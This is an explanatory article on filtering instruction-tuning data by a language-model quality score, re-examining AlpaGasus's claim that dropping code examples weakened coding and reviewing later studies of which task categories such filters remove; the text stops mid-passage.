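# Filtering instruction data by a single quality score: which tasks get dropped and how to check

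## How a language model is used to filter instruction data

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains a pretrained language model, which has only learned to continue text, to carry out requests. Developers gather examples of an instruction and a good response, and train the model to produce the response. The full set of examples before filtering is the pool. Pools now run to millions of examples, many generated by other language models, and developers often train on only a fraction of them. To choose that fraction, they commonly prompt a language model, the grader, to give each example a quality score, and keep the high-scoring examples as the selected subset.

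The score measures how good an example is but not which task it teaches, so a filter based on the score can remove most of the code, or most of the short mathematics, while keeping nearly all of the essays and advice.

### What one example contains

An example usually has three parts: an instruction, an input that may be empty, and a response. This description comes from *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami*, a survey of data selection by Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024). Here are two invented examples.

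| Instruction | Input | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function that tests whether a number is even. | (none) | `def is_even(n): return n % 2 == 0` |
| Summarise the passage in one sentence. | The town library closed in March for repairs to its roof. It will open again in June. | The library is shut from March to June while workers repair the roof. |

Before training, software joins the parts into one string, adds markers that separate the request from the answer, and cuts the string into tokens, the short pieces of text that the model reads and predicts. The model then predicts each token from the tokens before it. Only the response counts toward the loss, the quantity that training pushes down:

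L(x) = − Σ log P(x_j | x_1, …, x_(j−1)), summed over every position j from k to the end

Here x_j is the j-th token of example x, and k is the position where the response starts. The instruction and the input affect the prediction but are not counted in the loss. The total training loss is the sum of these terms over all examples, so a kind of task with few examples, or with very short responses, contributes little to it.

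### Why developers discard much of a pool

Some responses in any large pool are wrong, empty or irrelevant, and a model that trains on a wrong answer learns to give it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning* that quality is especially uncertain when a language model wrote the examples. Filtering can also save time and money. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) used it to cut a training run from 80 minutes to 14.

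Another belief is that a small, good dataset beats a large, noisy one. The best-known support comes from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). They tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on exactly 1,000 examples, then asked crowd workers to compare its answers to 300 test prompts with those of other models. The workers judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and at least as good as Google Bard's in 58%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues explained the result with their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that tuning teaches it which format to use with people. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) still describes it as a recurring finding that small curated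 datasets can rival or exceed large, weakly filtered ones.

LIMA is weaker support for a quality score than it may appear, because Zhou and colleagues selected for variety as well as quality. They took 200 questions from Stack Exchange communities in science and technology and 200 from the others, and evened out the sampling across communities. For wikiHow articles they drew a category first and an article second. They also added single examples from 50 different language tasks. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, 2,000 varied Stack Exchange examples gave better results than 2,000 wikiHow examples, whose prompts are all much alike, although both sets had excellent responses. (The two sources may differ in other ways, as Zhou and colleagues concede.)

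The hypothesis has held up poorly on tasks with checkable answers. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 examples of school mathematics. On GSM8K, a test of mathematical word problems, the LIMA copy answered 14.7% correctly and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to those problems, it preferred the LIMA copy in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics copy in 0.24%. In further runs, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more data. Accuracy in mathematics, coding and multi-step question answering rose roughly as a power of the number of examples. These runs tuned a model on one task at a time, so they don't show exactly how much performance is lost when a mixed set contains less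 code, but they give reason to expect a loss and to doubt that a preference test would reveal it.

### The filter, step by step

A developer first writes a rubric, a description of what earns a high score. *FineInstructions* (2026) uses a five-point scale that runs from an irrelevant answer to one that addresses the query without vague, repetitive or extraneous content. *LegalOne* (2026), a report on models for legal reasoning, has the grader give scores from 1 to 10 on several dimensions, including the validity and completeness of the reasoning.

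Next, a program sends the rubric and one example to the grader, records the score, and repeats this for every example in the pool. If the rubric has several dimensions, the developer has to combine their scores, for instance by averaging them or by requiring a minimum on each.

Developers then set a threshold and drop the examples that score below it. Some choose a fixed number on the grader's scale. *FineInstructions*, for example, keeps examples that score 4 or more. Others choose a percentile, so they know the size of the selected subset in advance. A fixed number means little without knowing which grader produced the scores. *Bagpiper* (2026), which describes a model for audio tasks, keeps examples whose average score over five dimensions exceeds 3. This rule kept 75% of the pool when the grader was Qwen3-235B-A22B, but all of it when the grader was GPT-OSS-120B, which scored even the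 lower quarter of the examples near 4.75.

Last, the developer trains on what remains. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, slightly simplified, the whole procedure is one line:

S = {x in V : G(x) ≥ t}

V is the pool and x is any one example in it. G(x) is the score that the grader gives to x, t is the threshold, and the colon means "such that". S, the selected subset, contains every example in the pool whose score is at least t. The original formula also includes the rating prompt, since changing its wording can change G and therefore S.

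Graders make mistakes even by their own rubric. *DKL* (2026) used Llama 3.1 70B to clean question-and-answer pairs for a test set, dropping any pair that scored below a perfect 10 for accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness. The filter removed about 71% of the pairs that human readers had found ill-formed, but gave the other 29% or so perfect scores. It discarded 26% of all pairs from one source book and 32% from the other.

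### One score per example, coverage for the whole set

A better grader would not solve the problem of lost tasks, because the formula applies to each example separately. If t is 4.5, the filter drops an example that scores 4, even if it is the only one in the pool that teaches database queries. It keeps the thousandth essay on time management if that essay scores 5.

Coverage is how fully the selected subset spans the kinds of examples in the pool, so it is a property of a set rather than of a single example. In the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs*, Wu (2026) similarly distinguishes quality, the correctness of individual samples, from diversity, the variation across them. Accurate but uniform encyclopedia text is high in quality and low in diversity. Wu also warns that aggressive quality filtering can discard rare patterns and knowledge from underrepresented domains.

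A percentile cut also ignores how examples overlap. Keeping the best b examples means choosing the subset of size b with the largest total score, as the formulas in Qin and colleagues show. Each example adds its own score to the total regardless of what else is in the subset, so a tenth near-copy of an essay adds as much as the first. Favouring coverage would require a term that depends on several examples together, which the total lacks.

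### Counting by category

To see what a filter has done, one assigns each example to a task category, such as code, mathematics, translation or extraction. Two numbers then describe the filter's effect on each category.

The retention rate is the fraction of a category's examples that survive. The representation ratio is the category's share of the selected subset divided by its share of the pool; a value below 1 means that the category lost ground. Suppose that a pool holds 10,000 examples and that a filter keeps 2,000 of them:

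| Category | In the pool | In the selected subset | Retention rate | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and general questions | 8,000 (80%) | 1,760 (88%) | 22% | 1.10 |
| Mathematics | 1,500 (15%) | 210 (10.5%) | 14% | 0.70 |
| Code | 500 (5%) | 30 (1.5%) | 6% | 0.30 |
| All | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 1.00 |

Code made up 5% of the pool and makes up 1.5% of the subset, a ratio of 0.30. Dividing the retention rate for code, 6%, by the rate for the whole pool, 20%, gives the same figure, so the ratio and the retention rate rank the categories identically within one filtering run. Only the ratio shows how code fared relative to the whole pool. If the filter had kept 6% of everything, the retention rate for code would still be 6%, but the ratio would be 1. The number of code examples matters too, because it would still have fallen from 500 to 30, which may be too few to teach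 much.

A random baseline is a subset of the same size as the filtered one, drawn at random from the same pool. In the example, a random draw of 2,000 would contain about 100 code examples, and 95 draws in 100 would contain between roughly 83 and 117. The filter kept only 30, which is too few for chance to explain. The baseline is also useful after training. A model trained on the filtered subset differs from one trained on the full pool in both the number and the choice of examples. Comparing it with a model trained on the random subset holds the number fixed, so any gap larger than the noise of training comes from the choice of examples.

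Counts by category measure coverage only coarsely, because thirty surviving code examples could cover thirty kinds of programming problem or could all be about sorting lists.

### Other ways to produce the single number

A language model grader is one of several ways to score examples. Any rule that ranks all examples by one number and keeps the top ones is a single-score filter, and the points about coverage apply to all such filters.

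Some scores are computed from a model's loss, without prompting the model to rate quality. The main example in the survey by Wang and colleagues is instruction-following difficulty (IFD). For each example, a model computes the average log-probability of the response tokens with the instruction and again without it, and the score is the first average divided by the second. If the averages are −0.5 and −2.0, the score is 0.25, which means the instruction made the response much easier to predict. If they are −1.8 and −2.0, the score is 0.9. The instruction hardly helped, so the example counts as difficult for that model.

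Small trained classifiers can replace a large grader and need less compute. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), classifiers give each response a 0 or a 1 on five aspects, and the sum is the score. The researchers tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on growing portions of the ranked data. Data ranked by the classifiers worked about as well as data ranked by DeepSeek-V3, and both generally beat random selection. Performance rose at first, fell as lower-scoring examples were added, and recovered once the training set was large enough. This only partly supports the preference for small, high-quality sets, since volume eventually made up for lower quality.

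Even length can serve as the score. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues found in *Long Is More for Alignment* that the 1,000 examples with the longest responses consistently outperformed the LIMA and AlpaGasus selections when GPT-4 and PaLM-2 acted as judges. This suggests either that the more elaborate methods had not isolated quality or that the judges favour whatever long responses teach. In *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) compared four simple measures by training separate models on examples that scored low, middle or high on each measure, with roughly equal numbers of tokens in each group. The length of the response relative to the prompt was the most reliable predictor of early training progress, though they ran each setting only once. They still advise against using any single measure as a universal filter, because this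 one may undervalue short answers that are correct and useful, such as the one-line Python function in the first table.

### Grader filtering in 2026

Developers still filter this way. In *OmniEdu*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a family of models for school teaching and used GPT-5.6-Terra to score candidate examples from 1 to 5, with rubrics that vary by task. An example had to score at least 3 on every applicable dimension and at least 4 on critical ones such as correctness. The pool fell from 440,100 examples to 121,318 at this stage, but part of that drop came from trimming a few oversized sources before scoring, one of them from 60,180 examples to 5,000.

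The ZGCM Team at Zhongguancun Academy used a model-based evaluator to sort examples into quality tiers for a tuning set of 4.9 million. Its rules combine several criteria and give some weight to varied capabilities, so they are less crude than a cutoff on a single score. *ZGCM-1* (2026) also reports a controlled trial on a smaller pool. The team tuned the same base model on about 2.08 million minimally processed examples and on the 1.145 million that passed the strictest checks. The average over six tests was 67.78 with the larger set and 68.83 with the filtered one, and the team concluded that quality matters more than volume. Most of the gain came from one reasoning test, BIG-Bench Hard, which rose by 10.1 points. HumanEval+, a Python programming test, fell from 73.78 to 67.56, while MBPP+, another programming test, rose by about 3 points. These scores don't establish whether the filter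 removed useful code examples, and a reader who saw only the average would have no reason to suspect it.

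## The Alpaca case: code after a cut from 52,002 examples to 9,229

The concern that filtering by a quality score can remove a kind of task dates back to AlpaGasus, one of the earliest studies to filter instruction data with a language model. Chen and colleagues posted it in July 2023 and presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, the following year. Training on the filtered data, less than a fifth of the original set, produced a better chat model. But the filter also discarded 88% of the code examples, and Chen and colleagues blamed this loss for the model's poor results on coding questions. The 88% figure is better supported than that explanation. The models are long out of date, but the study includes enough detail for readers to check its reasoning.

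### The experiment

Alpaca contains 52,002 examples from Stanford University, with responses by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Chen and colleagues prompted ChatGPT to rate each response's "accuracy" from 0 to 5 and then explain the rating. In practice, ChatGPT scored in half-point steps. After looking at the histogram of scores, they set the threshold at 4.5, which left 9,229 examples, or 17.75% of the pool.

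They then tuned the 7B and 13B LLaMA models on the full pool, the selected subset, and a random baseline of 9,229 examples. The model tuned on the full pool is called Alpaca, like the data, and the one tuned on the selected subset is called AlpaGasus. For each size, they used the same training script and number of passes over the data. Training the 13B model on the smaller set took one hour instead of 5.5 and cost an estimated $41 instead of $225.

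With the same number of passes over each dataset, the 7B settings work out to roughly 1,220 model updates for the full pool and 216 for the subset, so the random baseline is the fairer comparison.

### Better answers in chat

The main test used 730 instructions from four collections: 252 from Self-Instruct, 218 from WizardLM, 180 from Koala and 80 from Vicuna. GPT-4 read two models' answers to each instruction and scored both from 1 to 10. Because such judges tend to favour an answer for its position, Chen and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders. They counted a win only when a model won both times, or won once and drew once.

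AlpaGasus beat Alpaca on all four collections at both model sizes. It also beat the random baseline at both sizes, so the gain came at least partly from which examples the filter kept. Three people compared the 13B models' answers to 160 of the prompts and preferred AlpaGasus on 63 and Alpaca on 33, with 64 ties.

The result survived several changes to the set-up:

- With LLaMA-2 7B as the base model, the filtered version won 296 of the 730 comparisons with the full-data version and lost about 220.
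- With Claude-2 as the grader, a subset of about 8,000 examples gave a better model than the full pool on three of the four collections.
- With "helpfulness" in place of "accuracy" in the rating prompt, about 2,000 examples were enough to do the same.
- With a version of Alpaca whose responses GPT-4 had written, the filter kept 13,721 examples. The resulting model beat the full-data model on Vicuna and WizardLM but not on the other two collections, perhaps because a pool with better responses has less to gain from filtering.

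Using more of the high-scoring data also helped. Models tuned on random samples of 3,000 and 6,000 of the 9,229 examples did worse than the model tuned on all of them, and matching Alpaca took about 6,000 examples.

The prompt for the GPT-4 judge listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail as criteria. ChatGPT had already marked training examples down for a lack of detail, so some of the measured gain may reflect a preference for detail common to both models. GPT-4's ratings still favoured AlpaGasus on all four collections under a second prompt, which included an instruction not to let length influence the judgement, but that prompt also listed depth and level of detail as criteria. The instructions for the human raters included completeness but did not mention detail as such, and the raters' preference is the best evidence that the improvement was real.

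### What a score of 4.0 meant

About 70% of the examples that Chen and colleagues filtered out as low-quality scored only half a point below the threshold of 4.5. When they lowered the threshold to 4.0, the filter kept about 39,000 examples. ChatGPT scored in half-points, so about 30,000 of the 42,773 examples dropped at 4.5 must have scored exactly 4.0.

The appendix includes some rated examples from Alpaca and from Dolly, a set of about 15,000 examples that people wrote for the company Databricks.

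| Instruction | Response | Score | ChatGPT's explanation, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare commercial and investment banks (Alpaca) | A paragraph on their customers, services and regulation | 4.0 | Mostly accurate; needs more specific examples and more on regulation |
| Say how economics uses statistics (Alpaca) | A paragraph listing several uses | 4.0 | Fairly accurate; needs more detail and specific methods |
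| Define a bicameral legislature (Dolly) | "A legislative body comprised of two separate chambers." | 4.0 | Accurate and direct; could add information or examples |
| List at least seven crops grown in California (Dolly) | Seven crops | 4.0 | Accurate; California grows many others |
| List non-alcoholic drinks (Alpaca) | Seventeen drinks, with milkshakes listed twice | 4.5 | Comprehensive; contains duplicates |
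| Translate "Bonne chance" (Alpaca) | "Good luck." | 5.0 | Correct |

The definition of a bicameral legislature is correct and complete, and the list of crops follows its instruction exactly. Both score below the threshold, while the list with a repeated item passes. A short response can still pass, as the translation does. Correct answers seem to score low when they leave room for elaboration, in which case a rating nominally of accuracy measures thoroughness instead.

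ChatGPT's explanations are weak evidence about why it gave a particular score, because the prompt made it write the number first. At least one explanation is plainly wrong. An instruction in the training set asks for a banana to be classified as animal or vegetable, and the response reads "Animal: No, it's a vegetable." ChatGPT gave the response 2.0 on the grounds that the response had called the banana an animal.

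The filter certainly removed some bad examples, including a request to design a logo that had no output. But if the printed examples are typical, most of the discarded data was sound, only less detailed than it could have been. The model tuned on the 39,000 examples beat Alpaca on Koala and WizardLM, showed no advantage on Vicuna or Self-Instruct, and did worse than AlpaGasus. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the harm done by low-quality data. An equally good explanation is that the examples scoring 4.5 and above train the model to give more detailed answers, which the judge rates higher, and that adding 30,000 plainer examples weakens this effect.

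None of the printed examples is a coding task, so they don't show why code scored lower than the rest of the pool. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the discarded code worked. If Alpaca's programs contained more errors than its prose, an accurate grader should have kept a smaller share of the code.

### How much of the loss was the filter's doing

The WizardLM collection assigns its questions to 29 skills. The 7B AlpaGasus matched or beat Alpaca on 22 of them and did worse on seven, including code generation. To find out why, Chen and colleagues counted the training examples that contain the words Java, C++, C# or Python, in upper or lower case. They found 718 in the pool and 85 in the selected subset. This is a crude test, since it misses SQL queries and would count text about the island of Java.

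| | Pool | Selected subset | Retention rate | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, by keyword | 718 (1.38%) | 85 (0.92%) | 11.84% | 0.67 |
| Everything else | 51,284 (98.62%) | 9,144 (99.08%) | 17.83% | 1.00 |
| All | 52,002 | 9,229 | 17.75% | 1.00 |

From the same counts, Chen and colleagues calculate that the filter removed 88.16% of the code examples and 82.25% of the whole pool, and they call the rate for code "much higher." The gap seems modest as a difference of about six percentage points, but larger as a change in code's share of the data, which fell by a third, from 1.38% to 0.92%.

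A drop from 718 to 85 looks more dramatic than either, and most of it has nothing to do with the grader's view of code. A random baseline of the same size would have kept 17.75% of the 718, or about 127. The loss of 633 examples therefore divides into two parts:

- Size: 718 − 127 = 591 examples, which a random cut to 9,229 would also have removed.
- Preference: 127 − 85 = 42 examples, which went because code scored lower than the rest of the pool.

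The overall cut in dataset size accounts for 93% of the lost code examples. The other 42 are too many to attribute to chance and are fair grounds for criticizing the grader.

Restoring code to its original share of the data would mean replacing 42 other examples in the subset with code, which would bring the number of code examples to 127, compared with 718 in Alpaca. If 127 is too few to teach the skill, an unbiased grader would not have helped, and the remedy is to keep a larger subset or give code more than its original share.

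### Whether the missing examples made the model worse at code

Chen and colleagues conclude from the low retention rate that AlpaGasus is weaker at coding than at other skills because the filter removed so much code. They also conclude that training data should stay diverse and balanced across categories. That advice may well be sound, but there is little evidence that the filtering caused the weakness in coding.

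The appendix charts GPT-4's verdicts by skill for both model sizes. The table gives the verdicts on coding questions as wins, ties and losses for AlpaGasus against Alpaca.

| Questions | 7B models | 13B models |
|---|---|---|
| WizardLM, code generation (18) | 3 / 5 / 10 | 7 / 8 / 3 |
| WizardLM, code debugging (10) | 2 / 5 / 3 | 1 / 7 / 2 |
| Vicuna, coding (7) | 1 / 3 / 3 | 4 / 1 / 2 |
| All (35) | 6 / 13 / 16 | 12 / 16 / 7 |

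The 7B AlpaGasus did badly, but the 13B AlpaGasus was trained on the same 9,229 examples, including the same 85 with code, and came out ahead. On a coding question that the study showcases, the 13B AlpaGasus wrote the right code and Alpaca did not. If a shortage of code examples explains the first column, it must have hurt the smaller model but not the larger one. That could happen, since a larger model may learn more about programming in pretraining and need fewer code examples afterward.

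Chance is a simpler explanation. At 7B, Alpaca won ten of the 13 code generation questions that had a winner. A fair coin tossed 13 times gives a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time, and Chen and colleagues compared 29 skills, any of which could have shown such a split by chance.

They also used HumanEval, which scores code by running it. The benchmark, introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), has 164 hand-written problems. Each gives the opening line of a Python function and a description of what it should do, and the finished function must pass a set of tests, 7.7 on average. The 7B models scored as follows.

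| Training set | Code examples, by keyword | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 718 | 11.69% |
| Random baseline | about 127 (expected) | 11.59% |
| Selected subset | 85 | 12.20% |

The model with the fewest code examples scored highest, but the differences mean very little. A score of 12.20% is 20 problems out of 164 and 11.59% is 19, so the filtered model's lead over the full-data model is less than one problem. The 11.69% doesn't correspond to a whole number of problems, so it is either an average over several attempts or a misprint. The HumanEval scores show no sign of the damage that Chen and colleagues set out to explain.

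It doesn't rule the damage out either. A test on which every model solves about 20 problems can't detect a moderate decline, and completing short Python functions is a narrow part of programming. The test doesn't include fixing someone else's program or explaining one to a beginner. The GPT-4 comparisons cover more kinds of programming tasks, but GPT-4 judged the code by reading it.

The drop was clearer on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, where the 7B model scored 40.86 with the full pool and 38.78 with the selected subset. The chat comparisons had not shown this drop. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a two-point drop is hard to attribute to chance in which questions were asked.

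The smaller training set may be the main reason for this loss too, judging by a parallel experiment on Dolly, where the filter kept about 3,000 of the 15,000 examples. The Dolly results for both tests are below.

| Model and test | Full pool | Random baseline | Selected subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, MMLU | 36.25 | 35.01 | 35.83 |
| 13B, MMLU | 46.13 | 44.39 | 46.92 |
| 7B, HumanEval | 7.93 | 9.76 | 9.78 |
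| 13B, HumanEval | 14.63 | 10.98 | 14.92 |

On MMLU, the filtered subset beat the random one at both model sizes, which suggests that cutting the data did some harm and that choosing examples by score made up for part or all of it. HumanEval scores again did not fall after filtering. At 13B, the random baseline scored 10.98, about six problems below the full pool, which shows how much these scores can move even when examples are chosen at random.

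The explanation is also weak because Chen and colleagues counted only one category, which they picked after seeing its poor results. The 7B AlpaGasus also did worse on six other skills: code debugging, reasoning, commonsense, literature, art and philosophy. They report no retention rates for those subjects, or for mathematics, where AlpaGasus won nine questions and lost two. If the filter had also cut mathematics heavily, or had kept most of the literature examples, the link between retention and skill would look much weaker. A fair test would compare retention with results across all 29 skills.

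GPT-4 rated the 13B AlpaGasus at about 78% of ChatGPT's level on the WizardLM questions, with code and mathematics among its weakest skills. This comparison with a stronger model doesn't show whether filtering caused those weaknesses. A model tuned on the full Alpaca pool might have had them too, since the responses in both datasets came from the same source.

### The experiment that would settle it

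One could test the causal claim directly by putting discarded code examples back into the subset. Swapping in 42 of them for 42 other examples chosen at random would show the effect of the grader's preference with the subset's size held fixed. Swapping in all 633 would show whether the original amount of code matters. Each version would need several training runs, to separate the effect from ordinary variation, and more coding problems than HumanEval has. Chen and colleagues estimated that training a 7B model on 9,229 examples cost under $5. They didn't try these swaps, and no later study appears to have.

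Chen and colleagues also give no category counts for the Claude-2 selection, the "helpfulness" selection, or the selections from GPT-4's responses and from Dolly. Those counts would help to locate the cause. If Claude-2 had dropped code at the same rate as ChatGPT, the likely cause would be Alpaca's code responses or a tendency common to both graders. If it had kept code at the average rate, the cause would more likely be ChatGPT or the half-point between 4.0 and 4.5.

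The "helpfulness" selection would be especially interesting because ChatGPT gave about 42,000 of the 52,002 examples a score of exactly 4.0 on that rubric, and only about 2,000 a higher score. With so many examples tied just under the threshold, a slight tendency to rate one kind of task half a point lower could remove nearly all of it. The data for most of these counts are public. The released Dolly file includes each example's original category label, though those labels alone would not identify code.

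### Later re-runs of the selection

Researchers now use AlpaGasus mainly as a baseline, and their re-runs show mixed results for the chat gains and provide little evidence about code. In the most informative re-run, Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026, *Aligning the Query Space*) tuned three newer models on 1,000 examples selected by the AlpaGasus method, on 1,000 random ones and on the full Alpaca pool. They tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-5 scored from 1 to 10, and on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer, corrected for length. They also used BIG-Bench Hard, the reasoning test, whose answers a program can check.

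| Test | Training set | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Full pool | 6.69 | 3.64 | 7.74 |
| | Random 1,000 | 7.59 | 3.66 | 7.98 |
| | AlpaGasus 1,000 | 7.59 | 3.71 | 7.86 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Full pool | 4.88% | 5.77% | 6.91% |
| | Random 1,000 | 2.62% | 4.71% | 4.99% |
| | AlpaGasus 1,000 | 4.17% | 4.81% | 5.51% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Full pool | 73.2% | 58.4% | 76.7% |
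| | Random 1,000 | 69.4% | 57.4% | 72.3% |
| | AlpaGasus 1,000 | 63.6% | 56.5% | 71.9% |

On AlpacaEval 2, the AlpaGasus selection beat the random one with all three models, though sampling error could explain the margins, and the full pool beat both. The AlpaGasus selection also outscored a selection of the 1,000 longest responses with every model, so the grader's scores reflected more than length.

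On BIG-Bench Hard, the AlpaGasus selection scored below a random selection with every model. Two of the gaps are negligible, but with Qwen3-4B the gap was 5.8 points, on a test with a standard error of about 0.6. This is better evidence of a hidden loss of ability than anything in the original code finding, because both selections had the same number of examples and the test doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. However, it comes from one random draw and one model, and it concerns reasoning rather than code.

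Qwen3-4B scored 0.9 points higher on MT-Bench when trained on 1,000 examples from the AlpaGasus selection than when trained on the full pool. Training on 1,000 random examples produced the same gain, so the improvement seems to come from using less of Alpaca.

*The Harder The Better* (2025) reports better results for the method. It compares 2,600 examples from the AlpaGasus subset with 2,600 random ones and with the full pool, on AlpacaEval and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The AlpaGasus examples beat the random ones in most cases, and both small sets beat the full pool at every model size. The drop in MMLU scores that Chen and colleagues saw with LLaMA is therefore not an inevitable result of filtering Alpaca.

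Code hardly appears in this later work. *RAISE* (2025) includes AlpaGasus among its baselines, with subsets of 1% of Alpaca. Its tests cover two sets of knowledge and science questions, one of commonsense questions and one of school mathematics. Dong and colleagues leave code, among other settings, for future work.

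## What other single-score filters have dropped

The AlpaGasus study counted the code examples that its filter removed but found little sign that removing them hurt the model. Later studies more often show a model doing worse on some kind of task after filtering, but nobody has counted which examples were removed. Two of the studies below had a language model grade instruction data, as AlpaGasus did. Another ranked instruction data by loss and by similarity. The rest filtered web text or encyclopedia articles for pretraining, so their results are analogies rather than direct evidence.

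### Short mathematics in the Alpaca pool

The experiment most like AlpaGasus appears in *Safactory* (2025), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory on software for training and testing AI agents. Part of the software scores instruction data, and the laboratory tried it on the same 52,002 Alpaca examples. It scored them in nine ways, used each set of scores to draw 9,000 examples, and tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each subset.

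| Scorer | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| PPL, Norm_Loss | How predictable a model finds the text |
| IFD | How much the instruction helps a model predict the response |
| DEITA_Q | Clarity and accuracy of the instruction and response |
| DEITA_C | Difficulty and complexity of the instruction |
| Deberta | Coherence and grammar, from a classifier trained on human labels |
| FineWeb_Edu | Educational value |
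| ask_llm | A prompted language model's verdict on whether the example is high-quality |
| DataElf | The average of an example's percentile ranks on IFD and DEITA_Q |

Like ChatGPT in AlpaGasus, the ask_llm scorer is a grader. According to the laboratory, it gave higher scores to natural, long-form conversation and dropped most of the concise mathematics. The model tuned on the data it kept averaged 14.5 over three tests, compared with 18.1 for a model tuned on the full pool and 98.7 for the DataElf model.

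These averages exaggerate the differences. The laboratory rescaled the results of each test before averaging them:

rescaled score = 100 × (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The worst model on each test gets 0 and the best gets 100, however far apart their raw scores are. The appendix gives enough raw scores to convert roughly between rescaled points and win rate on AlpacaEval 2. DataElf came first on MT-Bench, with 6.21, and on GSM8K, with 66.7% against 62.6% for IFD in second place, so it got 100 on both. To average 98.7 over the three tests, it must have got about 96 on AlpacaEval 2, where its win rate was 64.3% and the best, from DEITA_Q, was 64.9%. A gap of 0.6 points in win rate therefore corresponds to about 4 rescaled points, which puts the worst model roughly 15 points below the best. The shortfall of 3.6 in ask_llm's average adds up to 10.8 rescaled points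 over three tests. If all of it arose on AlpacaEval 2, it would be less than two points of win rate.

The laboratory blames the missing mathematics, and its effect should show up on GSM8K. But the appendix gives exact figures only for the leading scorers and shows the others in charts, so the size of any GSM8K loss is uncertain. The report also doesn't give the number of mathematics examples before and after selection, and it has no random baseline.

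The software also grouped the examples by meaning, gave each group a quota in proportion to its size, and took the best-scoring examples within each group, rather than the 9,000 highest scores overall. If mathematics had formed its own groups, the quotas would have preserved its share. Either the groups mixed mathematics with other tasks, or the scorer kept long mathematical answers and dropped short ones. Selecting the highest scores across the whole pool could have removed more mathematics.

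The laboratory developed DataElf and made it the default in its software, so the method's large lead warrants caution. Still, averaging DEITA_Q and IFD is a plausible idea because it could offset some of their biases. The laboratory found that DEITA_Q favours long, well-formatted responses, while IFD favours responses that depend logically on the instruction. DEITA_Q did best on AlpacaEval 2, and IFD did well on GSM8K.

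### Information-seeking questions in Tülu and SmolTalk

In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) filtered newer data and did look at the mix of tasks. They started with two public instruction sets. The Tülu 3 mixture has 940,000 examples and leans heavily towards mathematics and code, while SmolTalk has 1.1 million, mostly multi-turn conversations. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to give every example a task category, an instruction rating and a response score.

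For a trial, they took a tenth of each set, about 200,000 examples in all. They kept an example only if its instruction was rated "excellent", the top rating, and its response scored 5 out of 5 for a conversation or above the median for a single exchange. About 80,000 examples passed. This filter combines two grades instead of ranking on one number, but it is similar to a single-score filter because neither grade depends on how many examples of each task survive.

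Information-seeking requests, such as questions of scientific fact, made up 25% of Tülu and 20% of SmolTalk but only 12% of the selected subset. Their share of the combined pool was about 22%, so their representation ratio was roughly 0.54. The filter kept about 40% of all examples but only about 21% of the information-seeking ones. This relative loss was larger than that for code in Alpaca, where the ratio was 0.67.

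It is harder to say whether the filtering did any harm. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

| Training set | IF-Eval | HumanEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu sample, 100,000 | 66.03 | 50.61 | 65.88 |
| SmolTalk sample, 100,000 | 65.66 | 52.44 | 67.70 |
| Filtered, 80,000 | 64.38 | 48.76 | 66.64 |
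| Filtered, with 3,000 examples restored | 63.94 | 51.22 | 69.45 |

Djuhera and colleagues suspected that strict filtering had removed examples that matter for coding and following instructions. They relaxed the thresholds slightly to bring back about 3,000 examples from categories that had shrunk. Scores on HumanEval and GSM8K rose, but the IF-Eval score, whose earlier drop the loss of those examples was supposed to explain, fell a little further. With the smaller SmolLM2-1.7B model, the IF-Eval score rose from 49.19 to 52.50.

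The HumanEval scores correspond to 80 solved problems for the filtered set, 83 and 86 for the two samples, and 84 after the repair. Differences that small could easily be chance. Djuhera and colleagues also single out information seeking, advice, creative writing and reasoning as the categories that shrank, and fewer examples of these would be an odd explanation for a decline in programming. They had no random baseline of 80,000 examples, and they compared the filtered subset with each source separately instead of with the combined pool. Their study documents the change in the mix of tasks well but does not establish that it hurt performance.

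### Short answers in pools of millions

*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger loss. The study didn't use a grader, so it is less similar to AlpaGasus, but it did filter instruction data, compare each filter with random selection and test seven skills.

Ivison and colleagues rebuilt the data pools behind two open models, Tülu 2 and Tülu 3, using each source dataset in full instead of the developers' sample. The Tülu 2 pool contains 5.8 million examples. About 71% come from Open Orca, in which GPT models answer questions from academic datasets. Another 23% come from FLAN, a collection of academic datasets rewritten as instructions, and fewer than 2% come from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. Each method selected 326,000 examples from this pool, as many as in the original Tülu 2 training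 set, and the researchers tuned Llama 2 7B on each selection.

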